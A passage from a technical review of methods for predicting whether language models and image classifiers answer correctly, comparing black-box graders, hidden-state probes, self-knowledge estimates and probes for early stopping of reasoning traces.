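A separate experiment by Totakura and Chakraborty is more believable. They trained classifiers on a small labelled set, then trained them further on images the classifiers had labelled themselves, using MetaErr to select which of these labels to keep. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels, accuracy was 47.4%, compared with 45.6% for the best competing method. The gains on clothing images and house numbers were also about two points. With 1% of the labels, MetaErr had no advantage in accuracy. The improvements are useful but modest, and a nearly perfect filter would probably have produced larger ones.

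The method also extends to tasks where answers aren't simply right or wrong. For estimating a person's age from a photograph, the second network predicts the size of the error in years. For outlining objects, it predicts how much the base network's outline will overlap the true one. The method was compared only with random ordering and one uncertainty method per task, and it beat both on all five datasets.

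### One grader for many models

For language models, Xiao and colleagues also use a second network, but theirs usually receives the base model's answer as well as the input. They fine-tune Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to reply "yes" or "no" when asked whether a named model's response is correct, and use the probability of "yes" as the confidence score. They train a specific correctness model on about 10,000 graded answers from one base model, and a generalized correctness model on about 80,000 from eight base models combined.

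They first tested whether a model can predict its own success better than another model can. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3-70B to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The predictor received only the question in one version, and both the question and the response in the other. The table gives AUROCs.

| Predictor | Qwen's success, question only | Llama's success, question only | Qwen's success, with response | Llama's success, with response |
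|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Qwen was the better predictor in every column, including the two about Llama's success. Averaged over both models, predicting their own success rather than the other model's raised the AUROC by 0.01 when they were given only the question and lowered it by 0.02 when they were given the response. The pattern was stronger without any training, with Mistral-7B judging its own answers with an AUROC of 0.63 and Qwen3-8B judging Mistral's answers with 0.84.

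Xiao and colleagues conclude that language models have little or no privileged knowledge of their own correctness, and that predicting correctness is a general skill a model can learn from other models' records. Their evidence supports this for models prompted or trained to judge an answer. It doesn't show whether the hidden states a model produces while answering contain additional information about correctness. *Masked by Consensus*, a 2026 reply covered in the next section, tests this directly.

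Pooling the records improved prediction. On MMLU, the generalized model's AUROC averaged 0.866 across the eight base models, compared with 0.825 for the specific models, and was higher for all eight. The generalized model also beat the specific models on trivia and on Spider, which involves turning questions into database queries.

The method worked on models it had no records for, which is the more useful finding for someone who can only use a model through a paid interface. The last column of this table comes from the generalized model, which was not trained on either of the two models.

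| Base model | Its own P(True) | Specific model, trained on its answers | Generalized model, no exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.877 |

Generalising to new questions was harder than generalising to new models. When Xiao and colleagues trained a predictor on MMLU and tested it on trivia, it ranked answers about as well as a specific model trained on trivia (AUROC 0.896 against 0.895). But the average gap between its stated probabilities and the real success rates was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the specific model. Recalibrating on 5% of the trivia data, roughly 700 answers, reduced the gap to 0.031.

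Much of this success seems to come from checking the answer, which gives a second opinion like that of the class probes in the IBM experiment. For Llama 3.1-8B, the generalized model had an AUROC of 0.781 from the question alone, 0.852 when it also saw the chosen option, and 0.890 with the full response. In the version that saw the option but not the full response, removing the base model's name lowered the AUROC by only 0.005, so the predictor made little use of which model had answered.

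The method could be less useful for the best closed models. An 8-billion-parameter grader will often not know the answers to questions that a much stronger model gets wrong, so it would have to rely on the type of question and the wording of the response. On Qwen3-32B, the strongest of the newer models in these tests, the generalized model beat Qwen's own P(True) by only 0.016.

### What each kind of access costs

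The table compares the three black-box methods with a probe on hidden states.

| Method | What it needs | Graded examples used | Cost of each prediction | When the base network changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | about 50 more replies from the base model | 1,000 to 5,000 | 0.89 seconds for Llama 3-8B | loses accuracy, but still works on related models |
| MetaErr | right-or-wrong marks on held-out images | part of the base network's training data | one run of the second network | needs new marks and retraining |
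| Generalized correctness model | the text of questions and answers | about 80,000 | 0.125 seconds on an 8B model | can work unchanged |
| Hidden-state probe | the base model's weights | from about 100 to several thousand | almost nothing | usually needs new hidden states and retraining |

A probe takes the least computation per prediction. Llama 3-8B has already computed its hidden states by the time it finishes an answer, and a linear probe multiplies 4,096 of those numbers by 4,096 weights, which is less than a millionth of the work of producing one token. Most of the computation goes into running the model itself. Sam and colleagues needed four professional graphics cards for Llama 3-70B, and customers can't run a closed model on their own hardware because they don't have its weights.

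Black-box methods add computation to each prediction. If a question and its answer take up 200 tokens, asking 50 follow-up questions means the model must process that text 50 times, a total of 10,000 tokens, unless the provider stores it between requests. Fewer questions may be enough. For Llama 3-8B on SQuAD, five to ten questions gave an AUROC of about 0.90 in 0.17 seconds, compared with 0.95 for the full set. MetaErr could in principle save computation by skipping images that the base network would get wrong, but it would not do so in the published experiments, because the ResNet-50 used as the meta-model takes more computation than the GoogLeNet used as the base network.

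A predictor can also look for warning signs in the answer itself, which requires no further queries and no access to the model. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that a predictor using ten features of the visible text matched or beat hidden-state probes on answers that models wrote themselves.

Labels cost money under either kind of access, because someone has to grade the answers. A predictor with few features needs fewer labels. For Llama 3-8B on Natural Questions, Sam and colleagues could guarantee with 99% confidence that their predictor would be at least 74% accurate on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. For the hidden-state predictor, which has thousands of features, they could guarantee only 45% by the same mathematics, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

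Customers of a paid interface also can't choose when the base model changes. The current version of GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and OpenAI plans to shut the model down on 1 April 2027. A meta-model fitted to its record would therefore last less than 17 months.

A predictor based on follow-up questions transfers partly to a different model, because its features mean the same thing for every model. One trained on Llama 3-8B had an AUROC of 0.83 on Llama 3-70B's SQuAD answers, compared with 0.89 for one trained on the larger model. An ordinary probe can't be transferred between these two models because their hidden states differ in length. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) proposes describing each hidden state by its relation to a set of reference points, so that a probe can be used on a different model.

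A provider can also alter a model without announcing it. Sam and colleagues could distinguish a 16-bit copy of a Llama model from a 32-bit copy by the replies to their questions, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.99. Such a small change could therefore disturb the confidence scores, but the customer would also be able to tell from the same replies that the model was no longer the one they had tested.

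## Whether a model's own hidden states predict its success better than another model's

Xiao and colleagues found that language models predicted their own success little or no better than another model's. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained to predict their own behaviour. Both experiments tested models' replies, though, and a model's hidden states could contain information its replies don't reflect.

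Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted the success of three language models from each model's own hidden states and from another model's. On ordinary test sets, the two worked about equally well. On questions that only one of two models got right, a model's own hidden states predicted its success slightly better for factual questions, but no better for mathematics. The way the researchers selected those questions probably enlarged the factual advantage.

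The probes in these experiments use the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, so they can't predict success by checking the answer, which Xiao and colleagues' grader could often do.

### Training a model to predict what it knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic's models to estimate P(IK), the "probability that I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". They added an extra output for this estimate and retrained the whole model along with it, which, unlike training a probe, changes the model's hidden states.

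For a model with 52 billion parameters, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.687 on programming, 0.624 on mathematical word problems and 0.606 on guessing the last word of a passage.

The estimate also depended on the information supplied with the question. P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, but rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

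Kadavath and colleagues saw that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is in general rather than whether this model can answer it. To separate the two, they compared two models of the same design and size, A and B, trained on different text. The trivia test set had 650 questions that only A answered correctly and 826 that only B did. The table gives the average P(IK) on these questions.

| Estimate | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
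|---|---|---|
| A's P(IK) | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| B's P(IK) | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model's estimate was about six points higher on the questions it got right. A measure of general difficulty wouldn't produce this pattern. But each model had trained on its own record of right and wrong answers, so the difference could have come from the records alone.

The researchers therefore also trained each model on the other's record. A and B predicted A's success equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. B predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.846 for A. Only B had an advantage in predicting itself, and the results were similar on the questions where the two models differed.

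### A direction learned from trivia

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) left the models unchanged and used a very simple probe, a single direction in the hidden states. Armstrong and colleagues also used a single direction, but to score finished answers rather than questions. The direction in *No Answer Needed* is the average hidden state for questions a model got right minus the average for questions it got wrong. A new question scores higher the further its hidden state lies along this direction.

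They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on OpenAI's text embeddings. These are lists of numbers that represent a question's meaning and don't depend on the model being predicted. They also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. They trained both the direction and the regression only on trivia questions. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

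| Test questions | Stated confidence | Question embedding | Model's own hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Olympic medals | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On new trivia questions, the embedding did slightly better than the hidden states on average and was ahead for five of the six models. A user who expects more questions of the same kind therefore wouldn't need the hidden states. They were much more useful when the kind of question changed, except on the word problems, where no method worked well.

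The direction worked fairly well with labels from only 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 questions were enough to match the full set of almost 50,000. For most models, the AUROC stopped improving around the middle layers. Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt asked for an answer. The hidden states for those questions lay even further toward the "wrong" end of the direction than those for ordinary errors.

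Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about the model's own abilities that isn't in the question. Their comparison with embeddings doesn't establish this, because an embedding can represent a question's meaning without making its difficulty easy to extract. Another language model's hidden states might have transferred just as well. The scores may simply reflect how easy a question is for language models in general. Among the birth years that Mistral-7B got right, the highest scores went to Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's, which most language models would get right.

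### How hard the question looks

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that such probes owe much of their success to the question rather than to the model's knowledge. If a model is good at science and poor at history, a probe can do well by detecting the subject. It can also detect questions that offer two choices, which the model will get right half the time by guessing. It can even learn which kinds of question have incomplete answer keys. For example, if the key for Daniel Bernoulli's field accepts only "physics", other right answers count as errors.

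To measure this effect, they gave the questions to sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama 3-8B would answer correctly. The encoder is too small to contain many facts and receives nothing from Llama, so the classifier's success should come from the question. On five sets of short factual questions, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83.

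Seo and colleagues then removed some of the shortcuts by testing on subjects that were missing from the training data and, for Mintaka, also dropping the two-choice questions. The table compares the encoder with a probe on Llama's hidden states. "One-word confidence" is a score based on the probabilities of Llama's first answer token when the prompt asks for a one-word answer. "Explain" is a set of questions that call for longer answers.

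| Questions | Small encoder | Hidden state | One-word confidence | Confidence and hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.692 | 0.890 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.731 | 0.761 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.721 | 0.794 |
| Mintaka, new subjects | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.755 | 0.749 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.629 | 0.854 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.623 | 0.700 |

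The effect is clearest for ParaRel, where Llama got nearly everything right in some subjects and nearly everything wrong in others. The encoder came within 0.06 of the probe, and both did much worse on new subjects. The hidden states also helped less on new subjects. Adding them to the one-word confidence raised the AUROC by 0.20 on the original ParaRel questions but by only 0.03 on new subjects. On Mintaka, adding them raised the AUROC by 0.07 on the original questions but lowered it slightly on new subjects.

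Seo and colleagues subtract the encoder's AUROC from the probe's and treat the rest as the contribution of the model's own knowledge. They report that this contribution grows once the shortcuts are removed. It rises from 0.06 to 0.13 for ParaRel, but barely changes for Mintaka and falls by more than half for Explain. The subtraction also probably overstates this contribution, because a larger encoder might detect signs of difficulty that a very small one misses.

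Ashuach and colleagues found another sign that the question matters when they reduced each question to "This text discusses" and a list of its names and nouns, then trained new probes on the resulting hidden states. On the three factual datasets, the new probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the new probes kept 76%, perhaps because words such as "eigenvalue" indicate a hard topic. On GSM1K, a set of school word problems, they did no better than guessing, since a phrase such as "savings account" gives little indication of how hard the problem is.

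Simple measures of a problem's difficulty can even predict success better than hidden states. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* used features such as the number of premises in a logic problem and the length of the prompt. For predictions made before the model started its answer, four such features were more accurate than every hidden-state probe on problems unlike those in the training data.

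Question difficulty doesn't fully explain why hidden states predict success. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether hidden states from the first 48 tokens of a response, before the model had stated its answer, could predict if the answer would be right. They raised the AUROC by about 0.05 over a baseline of token probabilities and question features. A probe on these states also separated right from wrong attempts at the same question, where difficulty is identical, with an AUROC of 0.74. But DeBERTa, another language model, did almost as well on these pairs, at 0.72, so the information wasn't necessarily private to the first model.

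### Swapping the hidden states

Ashuach and colleagues compared language models of similar size, which is a fairer test than using a small encoder. They used Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter embedding model. They recorded which questions each language model got right, then trained separate probes to predict this from the model's own hidden states, from each of the other two language models' hidden states, and from the embedding model's.

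Every probe that predicts Llama's success uses the same questions and labels, and only the source of the hidden states differs. For example, if Llama gets a question about a Bulgarian footballer wrong, the probe on Gemma's hidden states trains on the label "wrong" for that question, even if Gemma got it right.

The researchers used logistic regression at every fifth layer and averaged the AUROCs over the layers. The table shows how much better a model's own hidden states predicted its success than the best outside source did. Negative numbers mean the outside source did better. HotpotQA's questions usually require combining two facts, but the models received no documents and had to answer from memory.

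| Model to predict | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, all questions | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Llama, all questions | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | −0.005 | −0.014 |
| Qwen, all questions | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | 0.000 | −0.011 |
| Gemma, disagreements | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 | −0.035 |
| Llama, disagreements | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 | +0.012 |
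| Qwen, disagreements | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 | −0.060 |

On the full test sets, only Gemma's hidden states were clearly better than other models' at predicting their own model's success, and only on factual questions. Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside predictor of the other two models' success. Its advantage could therefore come from hidden states that represent questions better in general, rather than from information about Gemma that other models' hidden states lack.

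### Questions that only one model gets right

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that these results hid a real difference, because the models usually succeeded and failed on the same questions. Averaged over pairs of models, both were right or both were wrong on 77% to 83% of the factual questions, 82% of GSM1K and 72% of MATH. If Gemma's hidden states indicate that Gemma will get a question right, Llama will probably get it right too. A probe on Gemma's hidden states can therefore predict Llama's success without any information about Llama.

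To remove this substitute, the researchers tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own hidden states now predicted its success better than the other model's in all nine factual comparisons, by a statistically significant 0.015 to 0.034. Small neural networks gave the same pattern as logistic regression. In mathematics, a model's own hidden states still had no consistent advantage.

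The paper summarises the factual lead as about 5%. This is the share of the gap between the outside AUROC and a perfect score that the model's own hidden states close, not a difference in AUROC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a lead of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the gap, so the outside AUROC must have been about 0.50, the level of guessing, and Gemma's own about 0.53. By the same calculation, a model's own hidden states had AUROCs of roughly 0.50 to 0.57 on the factual disagreements, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 on all questions. They were better than the alternatives but still poor at predicting which of the two models was right.

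Averaging over layers understates the lead at a well-chosen layer, because the lead depends on depth. For factual questions, it was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the model, and grew from there. For mathematics, there was no consistent lead at any depth. In another version of the comparison, which used the best layer and added the larger Qwen3-32B as an outside source, Gemma's lead on TriviaQA was 0.081.

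*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) found a compatible pattern by changing the hidden states. The researchers disrupted the tokens that name a question's subject, then restored the hidden states one layer at a time to see which layers brought back the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether it knew the answer. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, restoring layers about two-thirds of the way through the network had the strongest effect. Earlier work had located factual recall about one-third of the way through. The advantage of a model's own hidden states over another model's thus begins near the depth where the model recalls facts and is larger in the layers that affect its judgement.

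### How the selection affects the lead

Testing only on disagreements, where exactly one model is right, penalises an outside probe for using the other model's success as a substitute, because on these questions one model's success means the other's failure. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 50 and both are wrong on 30, only A is right on another 10, and only B is right on the last 10. Suppose also that a probe on B's hidden states recognises perfectly when B is right and contains no other information.

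On all 100 questions, this probe predicts A's success with an AUROC of 0.79. On the 20 disagreements, A is right exactly when B is wrong, so the probe scores every wrong answer from A above every right one, and its AUROC is 0. A probe on A's own hidden states could also have an AUROC of 0.79 on the full set, with its mistakes spread evenly over all the questions. It would then tie with the first probe on the full set but lead by 0.79 on the disagreements.

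Ashuach and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They didn't retrain the probes on disagreements because an outside probe could then learn to reverse the other model's signal and use it to predict success. Without retraining, the outside probe still uses the signal in the direction that worked on the full set, which is the wrong direction for disagreements.

The selection can also reverse information about a question's difficulty. If the two models' results on a given question are independent, then

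odds that A is the one that is right = (odds that A is right) / (odds that B is right)

Suppose model A has an 80% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 30% chance on a hard one, while model B has a 98% chance on the easy question and 40% on the hard one. If their errors are independent and exactly one model is right, the chance that it is A is about 8% on the easy question and 39% on the hard one. A probe that correctly ranks the easy question higher for A will therefore do badly at predicting whether A is the one that is right.

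Something similar seems to have happened in mathematics. The published figures imply that on MATH disagreements, probes for Llama had AUROCs of about 0.4, whether they used Llama's own hidden states or those from the best outside source. The AUROC on disagreements therefore does not measure how well a probe predicts success, even when the probe uses the model's own hidden states.

A model's own hidden states had no lead in mathematics, which shows that selecting disagreements doesn't create a lead in every case, but not how much it enlarges one. Selection puts an outside probe at a disadvantage if the probe uses information about the other model's success, and the other model's hidden states may contain little such information in mathematics. These models wrote up to 2,048 tokens of working after the question, so their success depended on steps they hadn't yet taken. The GSM1K figures deserve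 particularly little weight, because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions.

The comparison with the embedding model is more informative because an embedding model doesn't answer questions, so its hidden states should contain less information about success. A model's own hidden states predict its success better than the embedding model's in all nine factual comparisons, which supports a real difference. The evidence isn't conclusive, since this embedding model was built from a Qwen3 language model and may have kept some of its factual knowledge.

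In an appendix, Ashuach and colleagues reply to a different objection, that the questions the models disagree on are harder. They argue that harder questions should hurt all the probes equally, whereas the outside probes declined more than the models' own. This is a fair reply to that objection, but it doesn't rule out bias from the selection. The outside probes would also decline more if selecting for disagreement had made the other model's signal misleading.

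The factual results probably show that hidden states contain some information specific to the model. In the 100-question example, the lead on disagreements appears only because each model's hidden states contain information about that model's own success. The example also shows that such a lead can be large even without an advantage on the full set, so its size is a poor guide to how useful the information is.

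A better measure would be how much adding a model's own hidden states to another model's improves prediction across all the questions, without selecting them by outcome. Ashuach and colleagues evaluated each model's hidden states only separately.

### Model-specific difficulty in mathematics

Hidden states can reflect more than how hard people find a mathematical problem. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. They trained linear probes on a model's hidden state before it answered to predict either these ratings or the share of its own attempts that were correct.

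The probes predicted the students' difficulty ratings more accurately than they predicted the model's success rate. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering, was 0.87 for the ratings and 0.64 for the success rate. Predictions based only on the words in the problem reached 0.72 and 0.47. For GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the students' ratings did.

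Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the model with people and with simple features of the text, but not with another model. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Ashuach and colleagues' experiment, in which a model's own hidden states predicted its success no better than another model's. A problem can be hard for language models in general without being hard for students, and another language model's hidden states might reflect that difficulty just as well.

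### Borrowing another model's hidden states

For someone deciding whether to pay for access to a model's internals, results on the full test sets matter more than results on the questions that exactly one of two models gets right, because a user can't pick out those questions without already knowing the correct answers.

When Ashuach and colleagues predicted the success of Qwen3-32B, the hidden states of the smaller language models did slightly better than its own on all five full datasets, by 0.006 to 0.020 averaged over the layers. A customer of a closed model could therefore grade a sample of its answers, run the same questions through a small open model, and train a probe on the open model's hidden states. The customer would not need the closed model's weights, and each new question would take only one pass of the small model. This method is untested on the strongest closed models, which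 may fail on different questions from small open ones.

Another model's hidden states might also work less well on new kinds of question. Ashuach and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, where it could learn which subjects the model usually gets wrong. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' experiment, the question embedding also predicted success slightly better than the model's own hidden states under those conditions, but it did much worse than them when the questions changed from trivia to cities or arithmetic. Neither experiment tested whether another language model's hidden states would predict success as well as the model's own after such a change.

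## Predicting success during long reasoning

Ashuach and colleagues' probes used only the hidden state at the end of the question, so they couldn't detect mistakes in the working that followed. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working, called a trace, before it answers. A meta-model can update its estimate after every step of the trace, and a user can stop the model early or start a new attempt. But a longer trace also gives a black-box meta-model more information. For two reasoning models, hidden states raised the AUROC by only about 0.04 over simple features of the text.

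### Length and hesitation

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) gives an example of how the chance of success changes along a trace. A model reasoned for 1,060 tokens about a word problem about people's ages, whose answer is 109. The researchers interrupted copies of the trace at several points and made the model answer immediately. It answered 99 at the start and after 128 tokens, 112 after 256, 119 after 384, and 109 at every point tested from 512 tokens on, about halfway through the trace.

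Reasoning traces that end in wrong answers tend to be longer. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compared two small reasoning models' right and wrong attempts at the same problems, and the wrong attempts were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. Each comparison uses the same problem, so difficulty can't explain the gap. *U-Space* (2026) points out that the lengths of right and wrong traces still overlap substantially, so length is a poor predictor of whether any single answer is right.

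How well length predicts success depends on the format of the answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested length on eight models, counting Qwen3 with reasoning on and off as separate models. Its AUROC was 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics, but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, length worked equally well with and without reasoning. It transferred badly to four other benchmarks, where its AUROC was 0.08 to 0.22 lower than on MATH-500.

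Visible hesitation in a reasoning trace also seems informative, but much of its predictive value comes from the trace's length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, counting expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807. Once Althoubi removed the part that length could explain, the AUROC dropped to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. A probe on hidden states could also get much of its AUROC from trace length, so it needs to be compared with a predictor that uses length alone.

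Token probabilities are harder to use when a model reasons before answering. When Althoubi combined six signals in a linear score for Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer's tokens raised the answer's score with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on. By the time a reasoning model writes its answer, the trace has usually determined what the answer will be, so the probability may mostly reflect how firmly the trace determined it. But the signals overlap, so the negative weight doesn't show that the probability would be misleading on its own.

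### Judging intermediate answers

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, checks it, and tries another approach. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct. They split reasoning traces wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new approach, and had another language model find the answer in each part and mark it right or wrong. The probe is a small neural network that takes the last layer's hidden state at the end of each part as input, though in many cases a linear probe was enough.

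Intermediate answers also provide more failures to train on, which are otherwise scarce. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 1,000 training problems from MATH yielded 6,259 intermediate answers, of which roughly 1,400 were wrong. The model's final answers were 88.6% correct on the test problems, and at that rate 1,000 final answers would include only about 114 failures. However, many of the 1,400 wrong answers come from the same problem, so they provide less information than 1,400 failures on separate problems would.

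The table compares a probe trained on MATH with probes trained on the same kind of problem they were tested on. GSM8K contains school word problems, AIME contains harder competition problems, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles. The calibration gap is the average difference between predicted and actual success rates.

| Test problems | AUROC, same training | AUROC, MATH training | Calibration gap, same training | Calibration gap, MATH training |
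|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| MATH | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| AIME | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| KnowLogic | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

On AIME, the probe trained on MATH still ranked answers fairly well, but its probabilities were far off. About 77% of the intermediate answers on MATH were right, compared with 35% on AIME, so the probe probably overestimated the chance that an AIME answer was right. These errors matter for early stopping, which depends on a fixed probability threshold.

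Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict, before the model wrote its next intermediate answer, whether that answer would be correct. Accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a part of the reasoning, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. Only the last figure beats always predicting "correct", which would have been about 77% accurate if the mix of answers was the same. The AUROC also rose towards the answer, which is better evidence that the hidden states contain some advance information.

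The researchers stopped the reasoning at the first intermediate answer whose predicted chance of being right exceeded a threshold. On MATH, a threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% without lowering accuracy. At a threshold of 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% when stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers and using a similar number of tokens.

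The probe is therefore better than a fixed cutoff, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare it with stopping rules based on token probabilities or on repeated answers. They also applied it to finished traces that they had already divided into parts, so the measured savings don't account for the work of finding intermediate answers as the model writes.

### Early stopping in wider tests

Later probes gave similar savings. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), using a probe to decide when to stop reasoning kept 98% of the accuracy of full reasoning and saved 26% of the tokens. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that probes could often identify a model's final answer well before the model finished its reasoning. *TERMINATOR* (2026) trains a probe to recognise when a reasoning trace has already reached the model's final answer. This target differs from correctness because the final answer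 can be wrong.

In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested ten stopping methods on five models and eight benchmarks. They recorded each trace once and replayed it for every method. The table gives percent accuracy on mathematics and science questions for three of the models.

| Method | Signal | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
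| Full reasoning | none | 82.4 | 82.1 | 76.6 |
| PUMA | intermediate answers | 79.9 | 78.4 | 73.8 |
| DEER | token probabilities | 77.3 | 74.0 | 72.7 |
| EntroCut | token probabilities | 77.3 | 74.1 | 71.4 |
| Thought Calibration | hidden states | 66.1 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| TERMINATOR | hidden states | 45.0 | 63.3 | 28.6 |
| No reasoning | none | 38.1 | 51.3 | 26.9 |

The two methods that use hidden states lost the most accuracy. For R1-Qwen3-8B, TERMINATOR was barely better than not reasoning at all. Nguyen and colleagues had to retrain both methods for these models, using only mathematics problems. The retraining could have caused the losses, so they don't show that hidden states are a bad signal for stopping. Still, the results show that a trained probe can lose a lot of accuracy when someone other than its developers sets it up. The methods based on token probabilities needed no training.

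Stopping early can also preserve a right answer that further reasoning would replace with a wrong one. When one method had stopped at a right answer, attempts from later points in the same trace were wrong 0.8% of the time for gpt-oss-20b on AIME problems, and 20.6% of the time for R1-Qwen3-8B on HaluEval. An ideal rule that tried 12 reasoning lengths and stopped at the shortest one that gave a right answer would raise gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on mathematics and science from 82.4% to 89.4%. No real method can be relied on to achieve this gain, because the ideal rule depends on already having the right answers and counts lucky guesses as correct.

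Checking whether to stop can use up most of the computation that stopping early saves. *Prune to Probe* (2026) decides when to stop by briefly suppressing parts of the model's computation once the model has stated an answer. It kept every right answer on a set of MATH problems and corrected six wrong ones, but it saved only 2.6% of the computation once its own checks were counted.

### Three kinds of failure

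A low predicted chance of success may mean that the problem is too hard for the model, so more attempts would be wasted, or that the model made one bad mistake and would do better to go back to the step before it. The prediction alone doesn't show which. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues tested whether probes can distinguish these cases in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

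They divided each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. The chance of success after step t is

Vₜ = P(the final answer is right | the question and steps 1 to t)

To estimate it, they had the model continue from that point, usually eight times, and counted how many continuations ended in a right answer. They did this at the start of every wrong trace and at about every second step after that.

A trace can recover from a bad step, so the researchers also define the best chance still to come:

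Vₜ* = the highest V at step t or any later step

They treat a trace as lost at the first step where Vₜ* is 0.1 or less. The invented traces below all end in a wrong answer, and each number is the share of eight continuations that succeeded.

| Trace | Start | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | beyond the model |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | lost at step 8 |
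| C | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | near miss |

All eight continuations from step 4 of trace B failed, but its chance of success recovers at step 6, so the trace was not yet lost at step 4. Trace C could still have succeeded from any point, even the last, so another attempt at finishing it might work. Starting over might also solve the problem in trace B, but continuing from step 8 would not.

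Of the 8B model's 24,871 wrong traces, 53% were classed as beyond the model, 38% as lost at one step and about 9% as near misses. The "beyond the model" label depends on this procedure, since more continuations might have produced a right answer.

### What the correctness probe misses

The main probe is a small transformer that takes hidden states from two layers at every step. Subhnil and colleagues trained it by labeling every step of a trace with the trace's final result. On new problems, its AUROC was 0.81 for both the 4B and 8B models. For comparison, they trained boosted trees on eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences, the position of the final answer, and how often the model checked its work or backtracked. These reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model.

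Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by 0.037 and 0.041, to about the level of the probe alone. The hidden states therefore seem to contain nearly all the useful information in the eleven features, plus a little more. These gains show only what the probe adds to the text, because the features include no token probabilities.

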